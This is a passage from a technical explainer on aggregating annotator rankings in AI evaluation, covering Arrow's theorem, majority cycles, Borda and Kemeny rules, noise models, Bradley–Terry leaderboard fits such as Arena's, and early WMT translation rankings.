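If three annotators each rank three systems at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce cycles. Cycles become more common as the number of annotators or systems grows. Real opinions aren't random, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

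Changing one annotator's ranking in the earlier five-annotator example could make the majority preferences form a cycle. Annotators 1 to 3 rank the systems Y, X, Z, annotator 4 ranks them Z, Y, X, and annotator 5 ranks them X, Z, Y. If annotator 3 had agreed with annotator 4 instead, majorities would prefer Y to X by four to one, X to Z by three to two, and Z to Y by three to two.

### Arrow's theorem

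Instead of testing rules one by one, Arrow listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The theorem, published in 1951, concerns a fixed, finite group of annotators who each rank the same three or more systems, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile. Three annotators can rank three systems in 2,197 ways if ties count.
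- Group ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every annotator strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each annotator orders X and Y. If two profiles agree on that pair for every annotator, the group orders the pair the same way in both.
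- No dictator: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the group follows on every pair in every profile.

No rule satisfies all five. Pairwise majority satisfies everything except group ordering.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to interpret. For a fixed set of systems, it requires that X and Y stay in the same order if annotators change their minds about Z but not about how X compares with Y. People often confuse this with a different requirement, that removing Z should leave X and Y in the same order. Arrow illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the vote, but this example fits the second requirement better, since the death needn't change anybody's preferences.

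### Why the conditions clash

The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) takes a rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship and identifies its dictator.

If every annotator ranks system Y either first or last, the combined ranking must also put Y first or last, even if the annotators are evenly split. Suppose it didn't. Then there would be two other systems, X and Z, with X ranked at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z. Now suppose every annotator who doesn't already prefer Z to X moves Z above X. Because Y is at one end of every list, they can do this without changing how they compare Y with X or Z. By independence, the combined ranking still puts X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, so by transitivity it puts X at least as high as Z. But every annotator now prefers Z to X, so by unanimity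 the combined ranking must put Z above X, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose every annotator ranks Y last, so by unanimity the group does too. The annotators then move Y from last place to first, one after another, and once all of them have done so, the group ranks Y first. At every stage each annotator ranks Y first or last, so the group does too, and Y must jump from last to first in the group's ranking in one step. The annotator whose move causes the jump is the pivotal annotator. In the table, the second of the three annotators is pivotal.

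| Profile | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the jump | Y first | Y last | Y last | Y last |
| Just after the jump | Y first | Y first | Y last | Y first |
| Test profile | Y first | X, Y, Z | Y last | X, Y, Z |

In the test profile, annotators 1 and 3 may order X and Z however they like. Every annotator orders X and Y as they did just before the jump, when the group had Y last, so the group puts X above Y. Every annotator orders Y and Z as they did just after the jump, when the group had Y first, so the group puts Y above Z. By transitivity, the group puts X above Z. By independence, the group's order of X and Z doesn't depend on where anyone places Y, so the group puts X above Z whenever the pivotal annotator does. The same argument with X and Z exchanged shows that the group also puts Z above X whenever the pivotal annotator does.

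The remaining pairs all include Y. Repeating the argument with Z in the role of Y shows that some annotator dictates the order of X and Y. This must be the pivotal annotator, because that annotator's move alone reversed the group's order of X and Y at the jump. The same reasoning applies to Y and Z, so the pivotal annotator is a dictator.

### What the theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem means that no rule can guarantee all the conditions before anyone knows the annotators' answers. A rule can still work on a particular profile, as majority rule does when it ranks the original five annotators' systems Y, X, Z. An evaluator who already has the answers can check whether a problem has arisen.

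Nor does a "dictator" need to have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee of three that votes by majority, one of whose members always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. That member is always on the winning side, and so meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, while influencing nothing. (The example depends on ruling out profiles in which all three disagree.)

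Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgements, not as truths like the axioms of geometry. An evaluator may therefore give one up after weighing the consequences.

### Restricting the profiles

Cycles can't occur if annotators disagree in a sufficiently orderly way. Suppose three chatbots differ mainly in the length of their answers, with X the briefest, Y in the middle and Z the longest. Each annotator has a favourite length and likes a system less the further its answers are from that length in either direction. Preferences like these are called single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that pairwise majority always gives a transitive ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of annotators is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median annotator, who has as many annotators wanting shorter answers as wanting longer ones. An annotator who wants enormously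 long answers has no more influence on the winner than one who wants answers slightly longer than the median annotator does.

No way of lining up the three systems makes Condorcet's profile single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. In a single-peaked profile, the system in the middle of the line is never anyone's last choice, but in Condorcet's profile each system comes last for somebody.

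With an even number of annotators, ties can make the pairwise results inconsistent. If one annotator ranks the systems Z, X, Y and another ranks them Y, Z, X, then X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, yet both annotators prefer Z to X.

In 1966 Amartya Sen found a condition weaker than single-peakedness that still prevents cycles. In every set of three systems, at least one must have a position (first, middle or last) where no annotator puts it. Single-peaked profiles meet this condition because nobody puts the middle system last.

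One unusual annotator can break these conditions. The first four of the original five annotators never rank Y last, so their profile is single-peaked. The fifth, who likes brief answers best, long ones next and medium ones least, breaks both Black's condition and Sen's. The majority ranking still holds because three of the five share the same order. In the version where annotator 3 agrees with annotator 4, the first four annotators unanimously put Y above X and tie on the other two pairs, and the fifth breaks those ties in a way that creates a cycle. An evaluator who left out the fifth annotator would be making the assumption true by removing the person who contradicts it.

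Letting annotators talk to each other first may be a better way to get orderly disagreement. Some political scientists think discussion leads people to see a choice in terms of one shared dimension, and limited evidence from polls taken before and after group discussions is consistent with this. But annotators' judgements are no longer independent after they have talked, which matters a great deal if the evaluator wants to treat their votes as evidence of a fact.

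### Giving up independence

The Borda count always produces a transitive ranking, but the order of two systems can depend on where annotators put the others. Suppose one annotator ranks four systems A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Each system gets one point for every system ranked below it, so A gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and B gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. If the first annotator moves B to the bottom, B falls to 6 points and A wins, even though no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

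The move could be a sincere change of mind about C and D, or a trick to help A. Borda is said to have answered this complaint by saying that his method was for honest people. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the problem isn't limited to Borda's method. If a rule accepts all profiles, always picks exactly one winner, makes it possible for any of at least three systems to win and has no dictator, then in some profile an annotator can get a better result by misreporting.

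The Kemeny rule stays closer to majority voting. It chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators' rankings, summed over all annotators and pairs. When the majority preferences form a strict ranking, the rule returns that ranking. When they form a cycle among three systems, it reverses the preference with the narrowest majority.

In the version where annotators 3 and 4 agree, the majorities are four to one for Y over X, three to two for X over Z, and three to two for Z over Y. The order Y, X, Z has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 disagreements with the annotators, and so does Z, Y, X. The other four orders have between 7 and 9. The Kemeny rule thus leaves a tie between a ranking with Z last and one with Z first. If the majority for X over Z had been wider, the rule would have chosen Y, X, Z, which violates independence because the order of Y and Z would then depend on more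 than the votes on Y and Z.

### Giving up a full ranking

An evaluator could rank one system above another only when every annotator agrees, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. This never produces a cycle, but it gives every annotator a veto. The original five annotators do not all agree on any pair, so every pair would be left unranked. Without the fifth annotator, Y would rank above X.

Less drastic changes run into a similar problem. Suppose we require strict preferences to be transitive but not ties, so that X can tie with Y and Y with Z while X beats Z. Gibbard proved that if the other conditions stay in place, every rule has a group of "oligarchs". When all the oligarchs prefer X to Y, X beats Y, and when even one of them does, Y can't beat X. That might suit a safety panel on which each member should be able to block a release, but in a general ranking it gives too much power to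 an oligarch whose judgements are unusual.

Naming a winner or a shortlist is often enough. The evaluator can report the Condorcet winner if there is one and ignore any cycle further down. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the Smith set, which is the smallest set of systems that each beat every system outside it. In Condorcet's example this set contains all three systems, so it doesn't narrow the choice. The evaluator can also use a maximal lottery, which picks the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

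### Using ratings

Arrow's framework allows only rankings. Sen proved in 1970 that using ratings instead doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the ratings are comparable between people.

Suppose each annotator's scores measure how strongly they prefer one system to another, but each annotator uses a private scale. We could then multiply one annotator's scores by a positive number and add a constant without changing what they mean. By independence, the group's order of X and Y can depend only on each annotator's two scores for X and Y. But rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 90 and subtracting 6,295 turns 71 and 70 into 95 and 5. The group's order can therefore depend only on which of the two scores is larger for each annotator, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

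Rescaling an annotator's ratings leaves their z-scores unchanged, so averaging z-scores allows each annotator a private scale. This rule always gives a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Sen's theorem it must violate independence. Any other way of standardizing the scores would also produce some reversal like the one in the earlier example, where two annotators' dislike of system C reversed the order of A and B.

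Sen's framework classifies aggregation rules by which changes to annotators' scales leave the ranking unchanged. The fewer such changes a rule allows, the stronger its assumptions about how annotators' scores compare. The maximin rule, which ranks each system by its lowest score from any annotator, is related to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off.

| Rule | Changes of scale that never affect the ranking | What must be comparable between annotators | Ranking from the five annotators |
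|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Borda, Kemeny | Any that keep each annotator's order | Nothing | Y, X, Z |
| Mean | Adding a different constant for each annotator, or multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number | Differences: a gap of 10 points means the same for everyone | X, Z, Y |
| Maximin | Any that keep the order of scores, if everyone's scale changes in the same way | Levels: a 40 from one annotator is worse than a 50 from another | X, Z, Y |
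| Median | The same as for maximin | Levels | X, Y, Z |

The mean and the maximin rule agree here for different reasons. The mean puts Y last because the fifth annotator's score is so far below the others. If that score were 39 instead of 10, Y would overtake Z under the mean but stay last under the maximin rule, because Z's lowest score is 40. The maximin rule ignores how many people dislike a system, so one careless annotator can decide the whole ranking.

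Levels may be easier to compare than differences, because annotators might agree on what "good" and "poor" mean without agreeing on how much better one is than the other. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki base their method of median grades on this shared understanding. With an odd number of annotators, ranking by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But if annotators have different thresholds for "good", the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

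Counting how many annotators find each system unacceptable requires even less, because the annotators have to agree only on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls. As with Boutilier's shared best and worst outcomes, the evaluator has to establish this agreement from something other than the ratings.

### Votes as evidence of a true order

Arrow's conditions are much less compelling when the aim is to discover which system is best rather than to combine preferences fairly. Where annotators rank system Z can be evidence of how well they judge X and Y, so there is no obvious reason to ignore it.

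The evaluator instead needs a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible vote for each possible truth. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ranking under which the votes that annotators actually cast would have been most probable. Take Condorcet's model of independent judgements, each right with the same probability p above one half. If a proposed true ranking agrees with a of the annotators' pairwise judgements and disagrees with d, the likelihood is proportional to

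pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ

Since a + d is the same for every proposed ranking, the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements. This is the Kemeny ranking, as Peyton Young showed in 1988. Of the 15 pairwise judgements made by the original five annotators, four disagree with the ranking Y, X, Z. Eight disagree with X, Z, Y, which is the ranking by mean score. For p = 0.7, the votes make Y, X, Z about (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 times as likely as X, Z, Y.

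Other noise models lead to other rules. Suppose each annotator names only a favourite, and is more likely to name the truly best system than any given rival. Then, as *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) explains, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the system that the most annotators name. Or suppose that the chance of an annotator giving a particular ranking doubles with each place the truly best system rises in it. The likelihood that a system is the best is then proportional to 2 raised to the power of its Borda count, so the Borda winner is the best guess. (The Borda count also turns up inside the Bradley–Terry model, which under ideal conditions ranks by it, as Halpern and colleagues explain.)

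Combining ratings also requires an assumption about noise, and that assumption determines how much an unusual annotator matters. If every rating is the system's true quality plus an error from the same bell curve, the most likely qualities are the mean ratings. A bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare, so the fifth annotator's 10 pulls the estimate for Y down from 61, the mean of the other four scores, to 50.8. If large errors are more common, and the probability of an error shrinks by a constant factor with each extra point, the most likely qualities are the medians. The 10 then lowers the estimate for Y only from 60 to 58. An evaluator who picks the median over the mean is therefore assuming that annotators make large errors more often than a bell curve predicts.

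Conitzer and Sandholm showed that only some common voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimates for a noise model in which annotators' votes are independent given the truth. Which rules qualify depends on whether the aim is to find the best candidate or the whole ranking. Without the independence requirement, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model. The existence of such a model is therefore a reason to use a rule only if the model is a believable description of the annotators.

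The two purposes of voting, measuring a fact and serving a group, are also closely related mathematically. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* cites a theorem that a rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to votes, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and we can read each term as one voter's utility. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the formula alone which purpose a rule is meant to serve.

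Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the reliability of a majority vote depends on how accurate and independent the annotators are. If five independent annotators each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more annotators join. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the better answer looks worse to non-experts, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that figure further. Independence matters as much as accuracy. A hundred annotators who all copy the same few people are no more reliable than those few. Similarly, running one AI judge a hundred times does not remove its fixed bias towards long answers.

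### How often do cycles occur in benchmark data?

Whether these problems matter in practice depends on how often the orderly conditions hold. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Beyond Arrow* for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI systems. The "voters" are metrics, such as accuracy or speed, rather than people. Each metric ranks the models, and the aggregation rule combines these rankings.

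Their main data come from HELM, a project that tested language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, they found exactly Condorcet's pattern:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

A search through many combinations of three metrics and three models found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The Borda count avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On high-school world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

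These searches needed only one bad case per subject. To see how common the problem is, Gordienko and colleagues also paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, giving 3,486 combinations and 198,702 profiles across the 57 subjects. Majority voting produced a transitive ranking in 93.7% of the profiles, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. In 40.9% of the combinations, the profile was single-peaked in every subject.

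The results depended heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics checked whether an answer was correct, in slightly different ways, and the other two measured running time and output length. When every metric measured accuracy, 99% of the combinations were single-peaked throughout, compared with 33% when at least one measured time or length. Single-peaked profiles were also less common in larger sets of models. With three metrics, their share fell from 92.6% for three models to 22.6% for nine.

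Gordienko and colleagues tested two further conditions that prevent cycles. Under group separability, any set of models can be split into two parts so that each metric ranks one part entirely above the other. Like single-peakedness, this condition guarantees that there are no cycles only if the number of metrics is odd. Under near-consensus, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. The next table gives results for three metrics per benchmark. PMLB and OpenML are collections of data sets for testing classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories.

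| Benchmark | Profiles | At least one condition holds | Majority gives a full ranking | One model beats every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The OpenML metrics were accuracy, training time and running time, which often conflict. Even so, half the data sets gave a full ranking, although almost none met a condition that guarantees one. Of the 19 data sets on which no model beat every other, 18 had a Smith set that excluded at least one model.

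These percentages don't carry over to human annotators. Near-copies of one accuracy measure agree almost by construction, which isn't true of people with different tastes. An evaluation may also have hundreds of annotators instead of three metrics, and just one with an unusual order is enough to make the profile fail the test for single-peakedness. That unusual order isn't enough by itself to create a cycle, because one annotator can change a majority only where the vote is close. So with a large panel, it makes more sense to count the pairwise majorities directly than to test whether everyone's preferences fit a pattern. Gordienko and colleagues recommend this direct check whenever their conditions fail, followed by a search for a Condorcet winner and then for the Smith set.

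## What do rankings built from pairwise comparisons assume?

Counting majorities is simple when many annotators have compared every pair of systems. On a public leaderboard, however, each visitor compares only a few of the many models, and some pairs get few votes. Leaderboards therefore often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which combines the votes on all pairs into one score per system. The model has no term for who is voting, and when people's preferences don't fit its assumptions, the resulting ranking can differ from what most of them would choose.

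### The model and its likelihood

If s(X) is the strength of system X, the model puts the chance that X beats Y in one comparison at

P(X beats Y) = σ(s(X) − s(Y)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and each extra unit of difference in strength multiplies the stronger system's odds by e, or about 2.7. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If X beats Y twice as often as it loses, and Y beats Z three times as often as it loses, then X must beat Z six times as often as it loses, or 86% of the time. If the model is true, a majority cycle can appear only by chance.

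To fit the model, the evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The logarithm of the likelihood has one term for each vote:

log L = Σ log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

If X wins 60 of 100 comparisons with Y, the best estimate of their difference in strength is log(60/40), or about 0.41. Only differences matter, so leaderboards choose a convenient scale. *RSI Arena* (2026) rates models with Arena's method and uses a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes when the answers don't differ in style.

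### How Arena uses the model

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, adopted the model in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Arena says it adopted the model because the ratings are quick to compute and the model is easy to extend.

Arena doesn't pair its models equally often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that new and leading models may appear more frequently, and that the site collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it. To keep popular pairings from dominating, Arena divides each vote's term in the likelihood by the probability of drawing that pair:

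Σ log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) / P(pair).

With reweighting, a vote on a pair that comes up 2% of the time counts half as much as a vote on a pair that comes up 1% of the time. Researchers quoted by Michigan Engineering warned that uneven numbers of comparisons can make a new model look stronger than it is. Reweighting evens out the mix of opponents, but it can't supply missing votes. A rare pair's result is still noisy because it depends on a few votes with large weights.

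Arena has also added terms for things that sway voters. Its style control accounts for differences in answer length and in the use of headers, bold text and lists. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more corrections, made in May 2026 for votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

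All these terms describe the answers or the circumstances of the vote, and none describes the voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows what this leaves out by comparing two populations that choose among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equally large groups, each with a different ranking, and all of them put f fourth. For every pair of models, 60% of people in each population prefer the one earlier in the alphabet, so the fit is the same for both populations and puts f last. Yet f is the favourite of 40% of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

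### Why the fit ranks systems by Borda score

Suppose there are so many votes that we know p(X, Z), the share of annotators who prefer X to Z, for every pair. Suppose also that each comparison draws its two systems independently, with probability w(Z) for system Z, and that a system drawn against itself counts as a tie. The Borda score of X is its expected share of wins against a randomly drawn opponent:

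B(X) = Σ w(Z) p(X, Z), where the sum runs over all systems Z and p(X, X) = ½.

If every system is equally likely to be drawn, this gives the same order as counting Borda points.

The average log-likelihood of a comparison is

Σ w(Y) w(Z) p(Y, Z) log σ(s(Y) − s(Z)),

where the sum runs over all Y and Z. If the maximum is at finite strengths, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero there. The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d). Collecting the terms that contain s(X) gives

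w(X) Σ w(Z) [p(X, Z) − σ(s(X) − s(Z))] = 0,

and therefore

B(X) = Σ w(Z) σ(s(X) − s(Z)).

The fitted strengths predict the right total number of wins for each system, though not necessarily the right number against each opponent. Let f(t) = Σ w(Z) σ(t − s(Z)). This function is the same for every system and increases with t, and B(X) = f(s(X)). So one system has a higher fitted strength than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

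Halpern and colleagues trace this result back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results, which contains the equation for B(X). Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated this result in nearly the form given here in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to training language models on human feedback in 2024.

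The proof doesn't require the model to be true, so an evaluator who fits the model to plentiful data gets a Borda ranking even if no set of strengths could have produced the votes. If each of the original five annotators compares every pair, that ranking is Y, X, Z.

However, the proof requires all systems to face the same distribution of opponents. Arena's reweighting makes every pair count equally, which amounts to setting the same w for every listed model. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the choice of w wouldn't matter in the long run, because the same strengths would explain the results of every pair. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which opponents are in the pool.

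### An extra system that changes the winner

Suppose three annotators rank three systems A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three to two and C by three to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has 3 + 4 = 7 Borda points, A has 6 and C has 2. Solving the equations for the fitted strengths gives the following predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share of votes | Share predicted by the fit |
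|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit predicts each system's total wins correctly. A, for example, actually wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, and the fit predicts 42 + 78 = 120. But the fit puts B about 53 points above A on Arena's scale and predicts that B will win 58% of their comparisons, although A actually wins 60% of them. More votes in the same proportions wouldn't correct this error.

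Without C, A leads B by about 70 points. All five annotators place C just below B, so C could be a slightly worse version of B that the same company entered. Adding C doesn't change any annotator's preference between A and B, but five of B's seven wins are against C.

B may still be the right winner. Two of the five annotators rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over those backed by a narrow majority, and they mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. B's unanimous win over C also counts in its favour if the aim is to find the better system, but not if the aim is to learn which of A and B these annotators prefer.

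Real leaderboards contain many closely related models. In July 2026, for instance, Arena added two entries for Claude Opus 5 on the same day, labelled "high" and "max". When the list is long, one more entry changes each model's average only slightly, but the models near the top can be so close that a slight change reorders them. Near-copies can affect the ranking even if annotators can't tell them apart. If B beats a system D by a wider margin than A does, each further copy of D raises B's average relative to A's.

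Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives an answer to a prompt less weight when other answers closely resemble it. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. Near-copies then split roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. The evaluator has to decide how to measure closeness, which is harder for whole systems than for single answers.

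With this remedy, B would still rank above A in the example. With weights of ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C, B's weighted Borda score is ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.575, while A's is ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.55. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly from one answer to a similar one, so that annotators split almost evenly between near-copies. But in the example all five annotators prefer B to C, as they might if C were the same as B except for an annoying habit.

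### Reducing the votes to majority labels

An evaluator could instead record only the majority winner of each pair and fit the model to these labels. A then has two wins, B has one and C has none. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by how many rivals they beat by a majority and always puts a Condorcet winner first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects that train language models on human feedback take a majority vote before fitting.

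With these labels the likelihood has no finite maximum, because A never loses and raising its strength always makes the data more probable. The same problem arises with ordinary votes whenever one group of systems has won every comparison with the rest. The usual solution is to subtract a penalty, such as (λ/2) Σ s(X)² for a small positive number λ. If all systems have equal weight, this adds a multiple of s(X) to the increasing function in the proof, so the order still follows the number of wins. But the sizes of the gaps now depend on λ, which the evaluator chose. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for programs that analyse data, fits its model with a penalty, and so does Arena.

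Majority labels keep A ahead of C, but they treat a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one, so the two annotators who rank A last have no effect on the result. The result reflects their views somewhat better if the evaluator takes a majority for each question instead of for each pair of systems, because B may still win on some questions.

### Ties and opponents in the early WMT rankings

Translation researchers argued over these choices years before chatbot leaderboards existed. Until 2016, the WMT translation contest relied on annotators' orderings of five translations. The organisers turned each ordering into ten pairwise comparisons, with ties allowed. *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) reports a manual evaluation of 148 systems. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied.

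In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) examined the 13,538 English–Czech comparisons from the 2010 contest and found that the treatment of ties could decide whether CU-Bojar, a system from Charles University, ranked above the commercial system PC-Trans. CU-Bojar tied in about a fifth of its comparisons, and PC-Trans in about an eighth.

| Score | CU-Bojar | PC-Trans |
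|---|---|---|
| Wins and ties, as a share of all comparisons | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Wins, as a share of all comparisons | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Wins, as a share of comparisons without a tie | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Bojar and colleagues suspected that counting ties as wins rewards a system for resembling its rivals, and recommended leaving ties out. Hopkins and May (2013) give an example in *Models of Translation Competitions*. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each wins a third of their comparisons, while the remaining third are ties. Both score 2/3. If someone enters B again under the name C, B and C always tie, so B's expected score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3.

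Even when ties are left out, a system's score still depends on its opponents. The organisers included a human translation among the systems, and it won or tied 95.9% of its English–Czech comparisons. Bojar and colleagues checked whether systems compared with it more often scored lower. The correlation was −0.43 for English–German but only −0.11 across all language pairs, so the effect was probably small for most of them.

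The official order could also contradict direct comparisons. CU-Tecto, another Charles University system, officially scored 60.1% against CU-Bojar's 65.6%, but won 37 of their 81 direct comparisons and lost 29. Bojar and colleagues then had six people, including both systems' main authors, compare the two systems' translations of the 63 sentences involved without knowing which was which. Three people preferred CU-Bojar more often and three preferred CU-Tecto. In total CU-Bojar won by 125 judgements to 118, but without one person who had favoured it by 32 to 20, CU-Tecto would have won by 98 to 93.

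Annotators didn't always agree with themselves either. When two systems produced identical Czech sentences, one annotator ranked them second and fifth. When shown them again, the same annotator ranked them fifth and fourth.

### Were the cycles real?

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, objected to all these win rates because they compare systems that had faced different opponents on different sentences before different annotators. Lopez proposed using the head-to-head results instead, with an arrow for each pair of systems from the majority's choice to the loser, labelled with the margin of votes. If the arrows form no cycle, they give a ranking. If they do, the method reverses the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal breaks every cycle. This set is called a minimum feedback arc set, and reversing it yields the same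 ranking as applying the Kemeny rule to the comparisons. Finding the set can take impractically long in the worst case, but Lopez's program needed only a few minutes for all the data.

Lopez applied the method to 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011, with between 880 and 17,875 comparisons each. Only nine tasks had no cycles. Across all 25, the majorities that its rankings contradicted had margins totalling 396 votes, compared with 1,140 for the official formula and 979 for the one that Bojar and colleagues recommended. The method is designed to minimize this total, so its lower figure doesn't show that its rankings were closer to the truth.

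The majorities in the English–Czech contest of 2011 formed no cycle, and the system CU-Marecek beat every rival. Yet both the official formula and the one without ties ranked it third, much as the Borda count ranks A second in the example above.

Many of the cycles may have come from small samples. In the worst case, the French–English contest of 2010, Lopez's ranking still had to reverse 24 majorities. Eleven of these were majorities of one vote, and none was of more than six. The contest averaged about 28 comparisons per pair, so margins of that size could easily arise by chance. Lopez's results show that the data didn't support a strict order of the systems, but the annotators as a group may not have had cyclical preferences.

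### Testing rankings by prediction

By 2012 there were so many proposed ranking methods that the WMT organisers published five rankings of the English–German systems without saying which to trust. Hopkins and May argued that researchers should compare methods by how well they predict unseen judgements. They also pointed out that a system is good only relative to a kind of text and a population of judges, since a company and the users of a web forum may want different things from a translation.

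For each contest, they set aside at least about 2,000 comparisons and fitted several models to between 100 and 3,200 of the others. They scored each model by its perplexity, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the annotators chose. A model that assigns equal probabilities to a win, a loss and a tie has a perplexity of 3.

The most successful model is similar to Bradley–Terry. It assumes that each system has an average ability and that the quality of its translations follows a bell curve around that average. A judge perceives the quality of two translations with some random error and prefers the better one, or declares a tie if they seem close. Because the model estimates all abilities together, it accounts for the strength of each system's opponents.

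This model predicted best on the data from 2010 and 2011. On the 2012 data, two models that averaged simple win rates did about as well. The organisers had left out the human translations that year, so the simple methods seem to have suffered in earlier years mainly because one opponent was far stronger than the rest. Hopkins and May's model also predicted well when they trained it on judgements from paid crowd workers, who agreed with each other 46.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for experts. The model's estimates for CU-Marecek and the two systems that the official formula had ranked above it were so close that any order among them was essentially arbitrary.

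A prediction test shows which model best describes a population's votes, but not whose votes should count. This model treats every difference between judges as random error, including an annotator's consistent preference for literal translations.

*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) compared three methods on ten language pairs from 2013. Expected Wins, WMT's official method in 2012 and 2013, averages a system's share of wins against each rival and ignores ties, so it is a Borda score with equally likely opponents. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate players on Xbox Live, estimates each system's ability and the uncertainty in that estimate. It updates both after every comparison, and updates them more when the result is surprising. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a win, loss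 or tie after training on judgements by researchers.

| Method | 400 comparisons | 6,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Wins | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Hopkins and May's model | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| TrueSkill | 48.4% | 49.7% |

TrueSkill has a clear advantage when data are scarce, but with more data the three methods are almost equal. None could have exceeded 52.5%, the accuracy of always predicting the most common result for each pair of systems. Nearly half of the judgements therefore depended on something besides which two systems were being compared, such as the sentence or the annotator.

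TrueSkill also reduces the number of comparisons needed by choosing which systems to compare next. At first it pairs them almost evenly, and later it concentrates on systems with similar abilities, because another easy win adds little information. Sakaguchi and colleagues separated the 13 French–English systems into several groups with 25,000 comparisons, whereas the official evaluation had used 80,000. However, this method makes the ranking more vulnerable if the model is wrong. Strong and weak systems are compared mostly with systems of similar ability, so their places on a common scale depend more heavily on the assumption that one ability per system explains all the results.

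### From a strict order to clusters

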